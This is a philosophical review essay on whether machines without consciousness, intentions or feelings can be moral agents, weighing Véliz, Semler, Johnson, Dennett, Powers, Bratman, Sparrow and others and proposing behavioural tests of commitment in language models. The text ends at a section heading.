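In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) adapts the "zombie" from philosophy of mind, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It cries at sad films but feels no sadness. Véliz's moral zombies donate to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult people and betray them, all without any empathy or guilt. She grants that one can imagine such creatures, just as a hurricane does harm without feeling anything, but she denies that one can coherently imagine them as moral agents. Algorithms that select job candidates or assess offenders resemble moral zombies in those tasks, so in her view they are not moral agents either.

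Véliz requires sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, which may be narrower than consciousness. A being that saw colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious but would fail her test.

Part of her argument is about understanding. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz argues that the robot is only following an instruction, and that the strain on the woman's arms is not a reason for it because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. If a moral zombie steps off someone's foot when told that it hurts, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given. She doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, provided he has some sense of what pain is like.

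The rest of Véliz's argument is about motivation. She follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. When people imagine hurting others, the memory of pain makes them flinch. She argues that for a machine that feels nothing, values could only be "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

Véliz also expects unfeeling machines to behave worse. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but a vaccination can make a child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine will still go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw. This prediction can be tested, and it would be false if machines without feelings handled unfamiliar cases as well as people do. It doesn't apply to moral zombies, which by definition handle every case as people would.

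Véliz's point about motivation has the same limit. Flinching at the thought of harm is one way an agent can come to hold back. A moral zombie behaves like a person, so something else must make it hold back equally well. To exclude it, Véliz has to show that the feeling matters in itself and not just for what it leads people to do. Like Bryson, she warns that designers will escape responsibility if people blame their algorithms, but that risk isn't evidence about what algorithms are.

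### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team that sets out to build a moral agent and can give its robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot may have access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available for memory, reasoning and action elsewhere. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, who require no mental states, Semler retains demanding criteria: a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that the robot could have all four capacities that these criteria require.

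The first is intentional action, which on the usual theory comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting, and people often raise an arm without noticing that they intend to.

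A critic will point out that all these people are conscious. Perhaps the traveller's belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. Even if some mental states involve no experience, it does not follow that a whole mind could consist of them. Semler has some support for the claim that it could, because the leading theories define belief by representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience. She also argues that if only conscious acts counted as agency, a driver who braked automatically would not be acting as an agent. The critic could answer that the driver's habits are hers because she is a conscious being who acquired them.

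Moral agents also need moral concepts, which is why toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Pain is a harder case, because how it feels seems to be part of the concept. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about someone else's pain. An agent with only this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. The agent would lack part of the concept of pain, but nobody has a complete grasp of any concept.

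The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares an agent without emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions sighted people draw, but he thinks she will miss some, such as why certain colours are calming. Semler thinks it is too strict to deny that she has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and can guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

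That seems right, but the woman learned her colour words from people who can see, and a machine might likewise depend on human beings for its concept of suffering. It could still use the concept well, just as most people who talk about quarks depend on physicists for that concept, but some of its moral knowledge would be second-hand.

The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, a responsive agent must notice the danger, treat it as counting against that route, and go another way because of it. It must also be disposed to choose differently if the relevant facts changed. Semler argues that a machine could learn of an injury from a description or from activity in the victim's nerves. Véliz says an agent must feel the pull of a reason, but Semler replies that people sometimes reach the right decision by reasoning coolly, and that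 fear and self-interest often lead them to the wrong one. If we learned that no feelings had influenced someone's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

The critic can accept this and ask how the robot differs from a navigation program that assigns a large penalty to injuries, which also changes its route when the penalties change. Semler answers that the robot would believe the quick route is wrong and want to do what is right. Whether a machine could want this in the relevant sense is a question about caring, and whether it could know what it was avoiding is a question about moral understanding, the last of her four capacities.

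### Understanding harm without having felt any

Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it. Semler therefore adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. On this account, a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out what is right or wrong in similar cases, and why. None of these abilities obviously requires conscious experience.

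Critics often cite psychopaths, who tend to be good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling. Véliz thinks psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong without appreciating it themselves. She cites evidence that the more callous ones also tolerate more pain. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality and simply be bad moral agents, or that their problem may be governing their own conduct. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, and they have experiences, so their case settles little about a being that has none.

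Semler gives examples of people whose understanding goes beyond what they have felt. A woman who has known ordinary sadness shouldn't claim on that basis to understand depression. A man who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that someone else is one. People recognise that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler concludes that this understanding doesn't come from their own experience.

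An obvious reply is that all these people have felt something. Véliz claimed only that one must know what it is for something to hurt, not that one must have been depressed or have been an octopus. Without that knowledge, an agent may take "the octopus is suffering" to mean little more than "the octopus is in a state that it tries to get out of". Semler admits that her examples don't rule this out, and that her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents need to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt some pain would help anyone to understand morality more generally.

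Critics have a reasonable initial case that moral understanding requires consciousness. Someone who has been burned knows from experience why people dread burns. An agent that had never felt anything could observe that people avoid fire and report that burns are terrible, but it would be relying on what others say. If understanding means seeing for oneself why an act is wrong, the agent's understanding would be incomplete.

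The second explanation is much harder to give. I may learn from my own pain that pain is bad for me, but not that I should care about yours, and many people who know what pain is like have been cruel. Some wrongs also involve no pain, such as stuffing a ballot box, or reading a friend's diary when she never finds out. An agent could see why it is unfair to exploit a cooperative partner by knowing what each side contributed and what each stood to gain. Even if gains and losses matter only because somebody feels them, as a critic may say, that is a claim about moral patients, and it doesn't follow that the agent must feel them too.

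The objection is therefore strongest when an agent has to judge cruelty, and weakest in the mixed-motive games that the functional account starts from. An agent that feels nothing might understand fairness quite well but know about suffering only from what others report.

### The argument from other minds

Nobody has observed another person's experience. We judge whether a colleague is a moral agent by what she says and does, without first establishing that she feels anything. If that evidence is enough in her case, it may seem unfair to require more of a machine that says and does the same things.

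But the evidence for a judgement isn't always what makes it true. A shopkeeper judges banknotes by how they look and feel, but a note is genuine only if it came from the right bank, so a good forgery would pass his inspection. Similarly, consciousness might be part of what moral agency is, even if behaviour is our only evidence that something is a moral agent.

We also have better evidence that other people are conscious than that machines are. A colleague has the same kind of body and brain as I do, so I have some reason to think she is conscious too. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, makes a similar point against Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that relationships between people already rest on how others appear to us. Semler replies that we can rely on appearances with people because we know that people have experiences, which we can't assume about machines. Appearances are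 even less reliable with language models, since they learned to write from human texts and would probably write about guilt whether or not they felt any.

Véliz acknowledges she can't prove that algorithms aren't sentient, but says she can't prove that rocks aren't either. She places the burden of proof on those who think algorithms feel, though she allows that caution may be appropriate if machines become much more like us.

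The argument from other minds thus shows only that we can't check directly for consciousness. It is more useful to imagine that we can. Semler's thesis opens with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and deals with people but whose insides scientists can't yet explain. Suppose TJ breaks a promise to a neighbour, admits that this was wrong and makes amends, and an infallible test then shows that TJ has never had an experience. Anyone who now decides that TJ did nothing wrong was treating consciousness as a condition of moral agency, while anyone who stands by the original judgement was treating it as evidence at most. People would probably disagree, and Semler warns that intuition may fail us about such a being.

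### Which decisions to give an agent that feels nothing

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) rejects what she calls Indifference, the view that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one for making a moral decision. She assumes for the sake of argument that both reason equally well. Even then, the artificial agents would not be moral patients, as human agents are, and they would have at most something that worked like the emotions humans feel.

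In her thesis, Semler applies this to particular jobs. A mechanic may have to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to a sick cat. The mechanic owes her a fair hearing and a competent repair, and an artificial mechanic could provide both. For a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her, Semler prefers a human being, because soldiers and commanders need a mutual bond and a commander ought to feel the weight of the decision and live with it. She would also exclude artificial agents from juries, because jurors should be the defendant's peers and open to the same judgement. Doctors fall in between, since an artificial doctor might be acceptable for a single screening, but a patient in long treatment may want someone who can care about her.

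Semler's argument for preferring people is an argument for preferring agents that feel. A human commander who sent soldiers to their deaths without feeling any distress would lack what she is looking for. She can accept this, since she denies favouring humans merely for being human. Her argument also assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients, and she notes that some philosophers reject this.

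Some of the consequences are odd. Semler says that an artificial moral agent would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of someone's rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. People could destroy it, reprogram it, or punish it for something it hadn't done without wronging it. Yet she also holds that it would be fully responsible for its actions. If punishing it when it is innocent does it no injustice, it is hard to see how guilt adds to the case for punishing it. She could say that guilt makes our criticism of it accurate. That would preserve a kind of responsibility, but without most of the usual idea of desert.

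Companies may already be in a similar position. If a company spills oil because of how it is organised, and no individual is clearly at fault, others can make it pay and change its procedures. According to Semler, people also want somebody to feel bad about the spill, and the company itself cannot. The comparison is imperfect because a company is made up of people with feelings, whereas her artificial agents would contain no consciousness.

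### Whether existing systems qualify

Semler's defence of non-conscious moral agents does not extend to the systems that existed when she wrote. She argues that language models and agents trained by reward lack beliefs, desires and intentions, and therefore don't act. She considers a reply from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who say that a landmine which chose its own targets would be very different from an ordinary one. In her view, greater complexity isn't enough for agency, since a hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind but neither is an agent. She thinks simulating action isn't enough either, since otherwise characters in video games would be committing real crimes.

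The point about simulation works better for some activities than for others. Simulating addition still gives the right sum, even though simulating a storm makes nobody wet. Similarly, a program that transfers somebody's savings has actually moved the money, whether or not it has intentions. Semler would call this behaviour rather than action, so the disagreement depends on what an intention is. Her thesis is dated January 2025, so the part of her verdict that depends on how well artificial systems reason about morality needs checking against newer systems.

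Noh and *Artificial Persons* would more readily ascribe moral agency or standing on functional grounds, but neither position directly conflicts with Semler's denial that current systems act. Noh's position is about how it is useful to treat a system, and the essay's is about what a system would have to be able to do.

### The same behaviour and the same organisation

Suppose both sides agree that a machine behaves like a decent person and has the same internal organisation as a person, with the same information reaching the same processes and having the same effects. They may still disagree about whether it is conscious. If functionalism is true of experience as well as belief, the machine would feel what a person feels, and an exact moral zombie would be impossible. Moral agency could then require consciousness without excluding this machine. Véliz suspects that sentience may need a biological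 body. If so, the machine would feel nothing.

If both sides agree that the machine feels nothing, further tests of its abilities can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether experience contributes anything to moral agency apart from its effects. Someone who holds the functional account will find it hard to see what else experience could add, because the machine restrains itself on the same occasions and for the same benefit as its human counterpart. Véliz's position requires her to reject that account, and she does deny that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one.

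Semler narrows the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of moral agent. Deontic moral agents, as she calls them, are those whose actions can be wrong, and they must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. Responsible moral agents must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Himma's point about shame concerns censure, and the best case for requiring experience concerns understanding. A critic could therefore be right about both and still have to allow that a machine without experience can do wrong. Véliz would disagree, because she thinks that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame.

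Semler describes a zombie that has hurt someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't know what being hurt feels like. The victim may accept the money and still want the zombie to feel sorry. Semler finds that wish understandable but thinks responsibility doesn't require the zombie to feel sorry. The wish is close to central in theories that base responsibility on felt emotions, such as P. F. Strawson's, and Semler concedes that her argument won't persuade people who hold those theories.

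## The objection that machines have no intentions of their own

A critic who no longer requires moral agents to be conscious can still object that a machine never means to do anything. The objection often combines the claim that machines have no intentions at all with the claim that whatever intentions they have belong to their makers. Each claim needs its own argument, because a chess program might really intend to win even though its programmers gave it that aim, and a program that nobody designed might still intend nothing.

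One example can test both claims. A program will play a single prisoner's dilemma on Friday, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. On Monday it reads its partner's code, works out that the partner will cooperate with a program that has committed to cooperating, and stores such a commitment. On Thursday it learns that the partner has already cooperated and cannot take the move back. Defecting would now yield 3 instead of 2, but the program still cooperates on Friday.

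### Johnson's argument from freedom

According to Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), philosophers traditionally count behaviour as action, and so as open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal mental state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
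4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions. The program in the example meets them if Friday's payoffs go to real people. Its stored commitment causes it to send a move, and the move affects how much the partner's owner receives. But she holds that no computer can meet the first condition, even if its internal states count as mental in some sense, because an intending to act comes from the agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so the difference must be that John freely formed an intention to act.

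She considers the reply that some computers are also non-deterministic, and answers that we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism resembles a human being's in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they never can be.

John's freedom is also hard to explain, and Johnson admits that it is somewhat mysterious. If nothing about John explains why he formed the intention and Jack didn't, the shooting looks more like bad luck than John's own doing. If something does explain it, such as John's recklessness, two programs could differ in a similar way. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral responsibility requires free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes.

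### Dennett's stance and Powers's causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires much less. We can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as rational and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they expect it to protect its queen. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires.

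Someone who assumed that the program in the example only wanted points would wrongly predict that it would defect on Friday. Crediting it with an intention to cooperate would give the right prediction, but so would reading its code, which may be just as easy with such a simple program. The intentional stance is more useful with programs that are too complicated to predict from their code.

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins uses a similar test. A robot acts intentionally if its behaviour is so complex that observers have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm, even if that intention is only apparent. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, objects that Sullins doesn't explain when an action counts as "seemingly" deliberate. Sullins's test, like Floridi and Sanders's test for agency, also gives different results for users and programmers,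 so the same robot could have intentions for one and not for the other.

Dennett himself requires more before a machine can be guilty of a crime. He wrote an essay on HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Sullins's summary, Dennett thinks such a machine could be a murderer, but only if it had beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. The program in the example has a commitment but no beliefs or desires about that commitment.

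In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) holds that a computer acts for its own reasons if it has internal states that are about things in the world and these states cause what it does. For him, intentions must be more than a useful way of interpreting behaviour. He imagines a computer that kills a man, Jones, because it represents where Jones is standing, that he is to be killed, and the command to use lethal force. If an electrical surge had switched the same circuits, the killing would not have been the computer's act.

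The program in the example passes this causal test if deleting its stored commitment on Thursday night would have made it defect. It is harder to show that the commitment means anything to the program. Powers accepts that a warning on a screen has meaning only for its readers, and that even a shovel is in a sense about the human hand, because its designer shaped the handle to fit one. The philosopher John Searle argued that all of a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, since the computer just manipulates them by rules.

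Powers replies that we have no evidence that a computer's states mean nothing to it. He says it is a mistake to look for reasons among its circuits, just as a brain scan of a man who has behaved strangely wouldn't reveal his reasons. This reply removes an objection but doesn't give much positive support for the view that the states do mean something to the computer. We also have no evidence that a thermostat's setting means nothing to the thermostat, and that setting too represents a temperature and causes the heating to come on.

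Gudmunsen suggests that functionalists should count a state as an intention because of what it does, as many philosophers already do for companies and other groups, instead of dividing intentional states into internal and external kinds. A thermostat's setting does very little, so the question is then how much a state must do to count as an intention.

### Intentions as plans

Michael Bratman gave an account of human intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister on Saturday. While she only wants to go, she still compares the visit with other things she could do that day. Once she intends to go, she has settled the matter. She looks up trains, turns down a lunch invitation that would clash, and reconsiders only if something important changes, such as her sister falling ill. On this account, an intention is part of a plan and guides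 later deliberation. Lu (2026) cites the account in *Meta-ethics and AI* to show that one can analyse intention without immediately appealing to conscious experience.

The commitment in the example persists after Thursday's news, as an intention should. But if the program only looks up the word "cooperate" on Friday and sends it, there is no later deliberation for the commitment to guide. The commitment is then more like an alarm clock that somebody set on Monday than an intention.

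A more elaborate program could come much closer. It might reserve the computing time it will need on Friday and refuse another job that needs the same hour. On Thursday it might calculate that defecting would have a higher payoff but keep its plan, because that isn't one of its grounds for reconsidering. It would reconsider if it found that somebody had replaced the partner's code. This program does most of what Bratman says an intention does. Critics who deny that it intends to cooperate must say what is missing. If they answer that it has no feelings or freedom, their objection is no longer based on what intentions do.

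Bratman's account also helps with MacIntosh's dilemma for Gauthier, that a disposition to cooperate must be either a mechanism that works against the agent's preferences or a stronger preference. A plan can be neither, since the elaborate program still ranks defecting above cooperating for Friday, but its plan guides it, and it can revise the plan. This doesn't show that keeping the plan is rational, so Haji's objection to Gauthier remains.

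### Whether the intentions are the maker's

Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral. Makers design artefacts to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and she says this gives them a kind of intentionality, though not mental states. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She then imagines a program that breaks into computers and learns which techniques work best. Its designer may eventually not know how it breaks in, but in her view it still "learns as it was programmed to learn". She holds that the designer, the program and the user act together, and that the program never acts alone.

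This shows that people's intentions can explain results they never intended, but not that the machine has no intentions. The programmer in the example intended to write a program that would keep its commitments, but he may never have heard of Friday's partner, and on Thursday he may even hope that his program will defect. So if anyone intended to cooperate with this partner, it was the program.

Selmer Bringsjord gives a more direct argument, based on a laboratory robot called PERI. PERI can hold a globe, which stands for doing something good, or drop it, which stands for doing something bad. A program written by people determines which it does. The programmers could add a random element so that PERI surprised them, but then chance would determine the result. PERI doesn't freely choose in either case, so Bringsjord concludes that it isn't a moral agent.

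Sullins replies that the argument would also exclude human beings. Culture, education and brain chemistry produce our beliefs and goals, and he regards socialization as a kind of programming. Since people may lack free will too, he doesn't make it a condition of moral agency. He also describes a paper by Joseph Nadeau, who concludes almost the opposite of Bringsjord. Nadeau holds that an agent is free only if it acts on strict logical proofs, so robots built this way would be the first moral agents on earth. On that view, FairBot, which cooperates when it finds a proof that its partner will, might be freer than its programmers.

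Simon replies to Sullins that parents don't choose each of their child's genes, whereas programmers choose what a robot can do. She adds that identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in their susceptibility to depression, which suggests that upbringing doesn't determine everything about a person. The twin evidence does little to support her reply, since nobody chooses their own genes either. The point about parents is better. On that view, earlier causes shape people as well as robots, but it makes a difference when one of those causes is somebody's decision about what the agent will be like.

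### Design and an agent's history

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot could have every capacity a moral agent needs and still not be responsible, because designing its character is like manipulating a person. If a neuroscientist secretly rewired an honest man's brain and turned him into an enthusiastic thief, his thefts would express his new character. But most people would hesitate to hold him responsible, because someone else gave him that character.

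Philosophers explain such cases in two main ways. Some think autonomy, or self-government, depends partly on an agent's history. Others think it depends only on what the agent is like now, such as whether he endorses his desires and can respond to reasons. Alfred Mele tests both views by imagining a goddess who assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing 30 years later. In every other respect he is like a normal, responsible adult. Those who consider only the present can say he is as responsible as anyone else, because nothing about him now is different.

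Gudmunsen defends a historical condition, that an action is autonomous only if its "causal source" is not something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor whose connection with the action holds most reliably when other circumstances change. The goddess would presumably have assembled a different zygote if this one hadn't served her purpose, so the man's action depends on her plan more reliably than on most of what happens to him. An ordinary person's actions don't depend on anyone else's plan in this way.

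Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally making or altering something so that it has a function. On this definition, people design every artificial system, including those that learn, but evolution designs nothing, because it isn't an agent and has no intentions. This is why he favors producing moral agents through evolution. The source of their actions could then be evolutionary forces rather than a designer's choices. Chance could also be the source, but he thinks that would be harder to achieve.

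Artificial evolution may still leave a designer in control. A breeder who wants gentle dogs relies on natural variation, but she chooses which dogs have puppies, so the gentleness of later generations depends quite reliably on her purpose. A programmer who runs thousands of random programs through a tournament and keeps those that honour their commitments is like the breeder. The argument works better if he sets up a varied environment without trying to produce any particular disposition, and commitment-keeping happens to survive.

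Sullins questions whether an action must belong to either the maker or the agent alone. He points out that people praise both a good guide dog and its trainer, and he compares programmers to parents, who contribute to a child's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. His argument is somewhat plausible, but Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a trainer works with an animal that already has its own wants, while a programmer may supply all of a robot's aims.

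Even if the design objection succeeds, it doesn't show that machines have no intentions. The rewired thief intends to steal, and his victims can reasonably say that the theft was wrong even if he isn't to blame. So if we separate wrongdoing from responsibility, an agent's history bears mainly on responsibility.

### Whether training makes a difference

A programmer can write each of an agent's rules by hand, or train a neural network by choosing the data and the rewards. The training process determines the rest, often in ways that surprise the programmer, so a trained disposition might seem to belong to the agent more than a hand-written rule does.

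Lu disagrees, at least about current systems. Lu argues that developers still decide which values to train for, so a language model that refuses a harmful request is following constraints imposed from outside. Gudmunsen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing training to deference. People are uneasy about someone who adopts a moral view only because an expert holds it, perhaps because she gives up some of her autonomy. A system that learns from supervisors' approval also takes its moral reasons from them. However, he considers language models, which learn largely from human writing, a borderline case.

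His idea of a causal source suggests that training can tie an agent to its makers more closely than a handwritten rule does. A programmer may write a rule once and never revisit it, but a company can test a model, find that it breaks promises, and retrain it until it keeps them. This process will produce a promise-keeping model from many different starting points, so the result depends reliably on what the company wants. The connection is looser for traits nobody intended. When Tennant and colleagues penalised a model only for defecting against cooperators, it also came to prefer cooperation in general. That general preference seems a better candidate for being the model's own than the one they trained it to have. But by the same reasoning, a model's unplanned vices would be more its own than the virtues its makers trained into it, which many people would find hard to accept.

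Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, go further and deny that current AI systems, including language models, have genuine goals. They argue that a bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas a model optimises objectives that people specified in advance. But natural selection gave the bacterium its goal, and the bacterium can't revise it either. The contrast therefore has to rest on the bacterium keeping itself alive. That may show that it has something at stake, but it doesn't show that it has intentions.

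Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grow up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. This comparison supports the claim that the values aren't authentically the system's own, but not the claim that the system has no goals, since people who grow up under oppression have intentions and act on them.

Lu proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds them inconsistent. On this view, current language models fail because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and cannot derive the principles they should follow. But the fact that a model predicts words doesn't settle whether it can reason about principles, because a description of a person's nerve cells would leave out reasoning too. The important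 question is whether a model can work out a principle that it did not simply take from its training, which experimenters can investigate.

Lu illustrates the difference with two game-playing computers. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people credited its vast search and the rules its engineers had supplied. When AlphaGo and its successors beat the best human players at Go, people began to credit the systems with insight, because they had found new strategies that professionals then studied. The comparison supports the idea that a learning system can have methods of its own. But AlphaGo's makers gave it the aim of winning, and it never evaluated that aim. A model could likewise find new ways to be fair without having chosen fairness.

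### Evidence of intention and of ownership

When a language model writes "I will cooperate", that is little evidence that it intends to, since its training text is full of promises. Bratman's account suggests better tests. Experimenters could have a model make a commitment early in a long task, then later offer it more points for breaking it, give it a job that conflicts with that commitment, or reveal that its partner had cheated. If the model has an intention, it should refuse the points, notice the conflict without a reminder, and reconsider when it learns about the cheating. An otherwise identical run without the commitment would show whether the commitment caused this behavior.

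Powers's causal test requires access to the model's internal states. Researchers could look for a pattern of network activity that encodes the commitment, and then alter it. If the model's move, its refusal of conflicting jobs and its explanation of its plans all changed together, the pattern would be functioning as an intention. If only the explanation changed, the pattern would probably have more to do with how the model talks than with what it intends. Storing a commitment in written notes needn't rule out an intention, because people also rely on diaries, but the model would have to use the notes in planning rather than merely repeat them.

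Showing that an intention is the model's own requires different evidence. Researchers could vary the developers' aims and see how closely the model's commitments follow them. They could also test whether the model extends a principle to cases unlike those in its training, identifies conflicts between its principles, and keeps its revised view without being rewarded for it.

The tests can conflict. A model that abandons its commitments whenever a user argues with it has not settled on any, but a model that never changes its principles, whatever the argument, fails the condition about revising them. Experimenters would therefore have to vary the quality of the arguments and check whether the model gives up its commitments in response to good arguments but not bad ones.

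## The objection that machines do not really care

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. He does this because honesty is good for business. According to Kant, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. Some critics think a machine could never do better than this, because even if it intended to be fair and always succeeded, fairness wouldn't matter to it.

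The shopkeeper is an awkward example for these critics, because nobody doubts that he is a moral agent. He would do wrong if he cheated the child, and he doesn't do wrong by treating her fairly for a poor reason. The critics therefore have to claim that a machine lacks the ability to be honest for the right reason, which the shopkeeper has but doesn't use.

### Soldiers and psychopaths

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made this claim in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, finds two arguments in their work. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a code, and machines can only follow codes. The other is that a machine with a perfect moral code still wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it wouldn't act for reasons at all.

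The argument about codes is weak against machines that learn. A neural network runs on computer code, but that code contains no list of moral rules, and the developers may be unable to state any rules that the network's judgements follow. Those judgements may still be bad, but people can find that out only by testing the network.

The argument about reasons relies on cases involving people. Suppose a soldier enlists because he hates the enemy's race, but kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to fight. Purves and his co-authors also imagine a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but doesn't see the harm an act would do as a reason against it. If it is wrong to deploy him even when he obeys every rule, it seems equally wrong to deploy a machine that doesn't see harm as a reason either.

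Madock replies by imagining a war fought only by machines, in a zone without civilians, whose result both sides accept. Nobody is hurt, yet the argument still counts against using the machines, which Madock considers absurd. But Purves and his co-authors allow that other considerations can outweigh their objection, and saving every soldier's life would surely do so. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) offers a better reply for real wars. Soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, so it may be preferable to send machines that cannot act for the wrong ones. This supports deploying the machines, but it depends on their having no reasons of their own, which is what the critics of artificial moral agency wanted to show.

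Machines are often compared to psychopaths, and the sociopath is one version of this comparison. It concerns motivation as well as moral understanding. A machine that had learned moral rules without caring about anyone would seem like a psychopath who knows what is wrong but isn't moved by it.

The comparison with psychopaths is less damaging than it sounds. People fear psychopaths mainly because of what they do. A psychopath may want money or excitement as much as anyone, and concern for others does little to restrain him. A machine that reliably refrained from harming others would not be dangerous in the way he is. People may be uneasy about a rule-abiding sociopath because they reasonably suspect that he will eventually find a situation the rules don't cover.

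That probably doesn't explain all of the unease. Suppose a woman learns that a friend visited her in hospital every day only to practise his bedside manner for a medical exam. He never missed a visit and has now passed the exam, so she has nothing to fear from him. She will still feel that she was wrong about what the visits meant.

### Remorse and appearances

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) bases the objection on the nature of moral decisions. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. Intensive treatment would probably give his father another ten years of life, in poorer health. Without it, his father would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well that night.

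Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. Using an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or trusting a good mechanic's diagnosis of an engine, would not be shallow, because anyone competent could do the calculation or the diagnosis for us. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is different because it belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, however good the advice was.

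The example shows that Adam cannot hand his decision over to an app. This doesn't rule out machines as moral agents, because he couldn't hand it over to a wise aunt either, and she is a moral agent. Sparrow therefore also needs to claim that no decision could be a machine's own in the way this one is Adam's. He argues that a machine could have such a decision only if it made sense to say that guilt had blighted its life or that forgiveness had transformed it, and he struggles to imagine this ever being true of a machine.

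Sparrow also thinks that moral advice gets some of its authority from the life of the person who gives it. A remark that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived by it. Machines have no such lives and lack the faces and bodies that help people distinguish sincere remorse from a performance. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, since nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one.

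Sparrow may underestimate how much people could learn from a machine's record. If an artificial agent worked with the same people for years, remembered what it had done, and kept difficult promises to them, they would have some reason to trust it more than a newly installed one. Facial expression also seems less important than Sparrow suggests, because a person whose face is paralysed can feel remorse and convince others of it. Sparrow could reply that we already know such a person is the kind of being that feels remorse. He allows that a machine might in principle earn a similar place in our lives, but suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine.

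Coeckelbergh would reply that people already rely on appearances with one another, even when they assign blame. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he argues that a court deciding whether a murderer acted freely has to reconstruct the crime and imagine itself in the murderer's position. However well it does this, it is still judging by how he appears. Coeckelbergh proposes that we likewise ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to machines to the extent that they appear similar to us.

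Sparrow answers that we don't normally infer other people's feelings from evidence. We see grief in a friend's face and have no reason to doubt it, whereas no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubt about whether it feels anything. That seems too strong, since people do sometimes doubt each other's tears and later settle the question. But such cases also count against Coeckelbergh, because they show that appearing to care is only evidence of caring. When a man discovers that his attentive nephew was only after his money, he concludes that the nephew never cared, despite years of appearing to. Coeckelbergh says that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame, so his proposal gives us a way to treat machines but doesn't show that they care.

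### Frank on emotions as commitments

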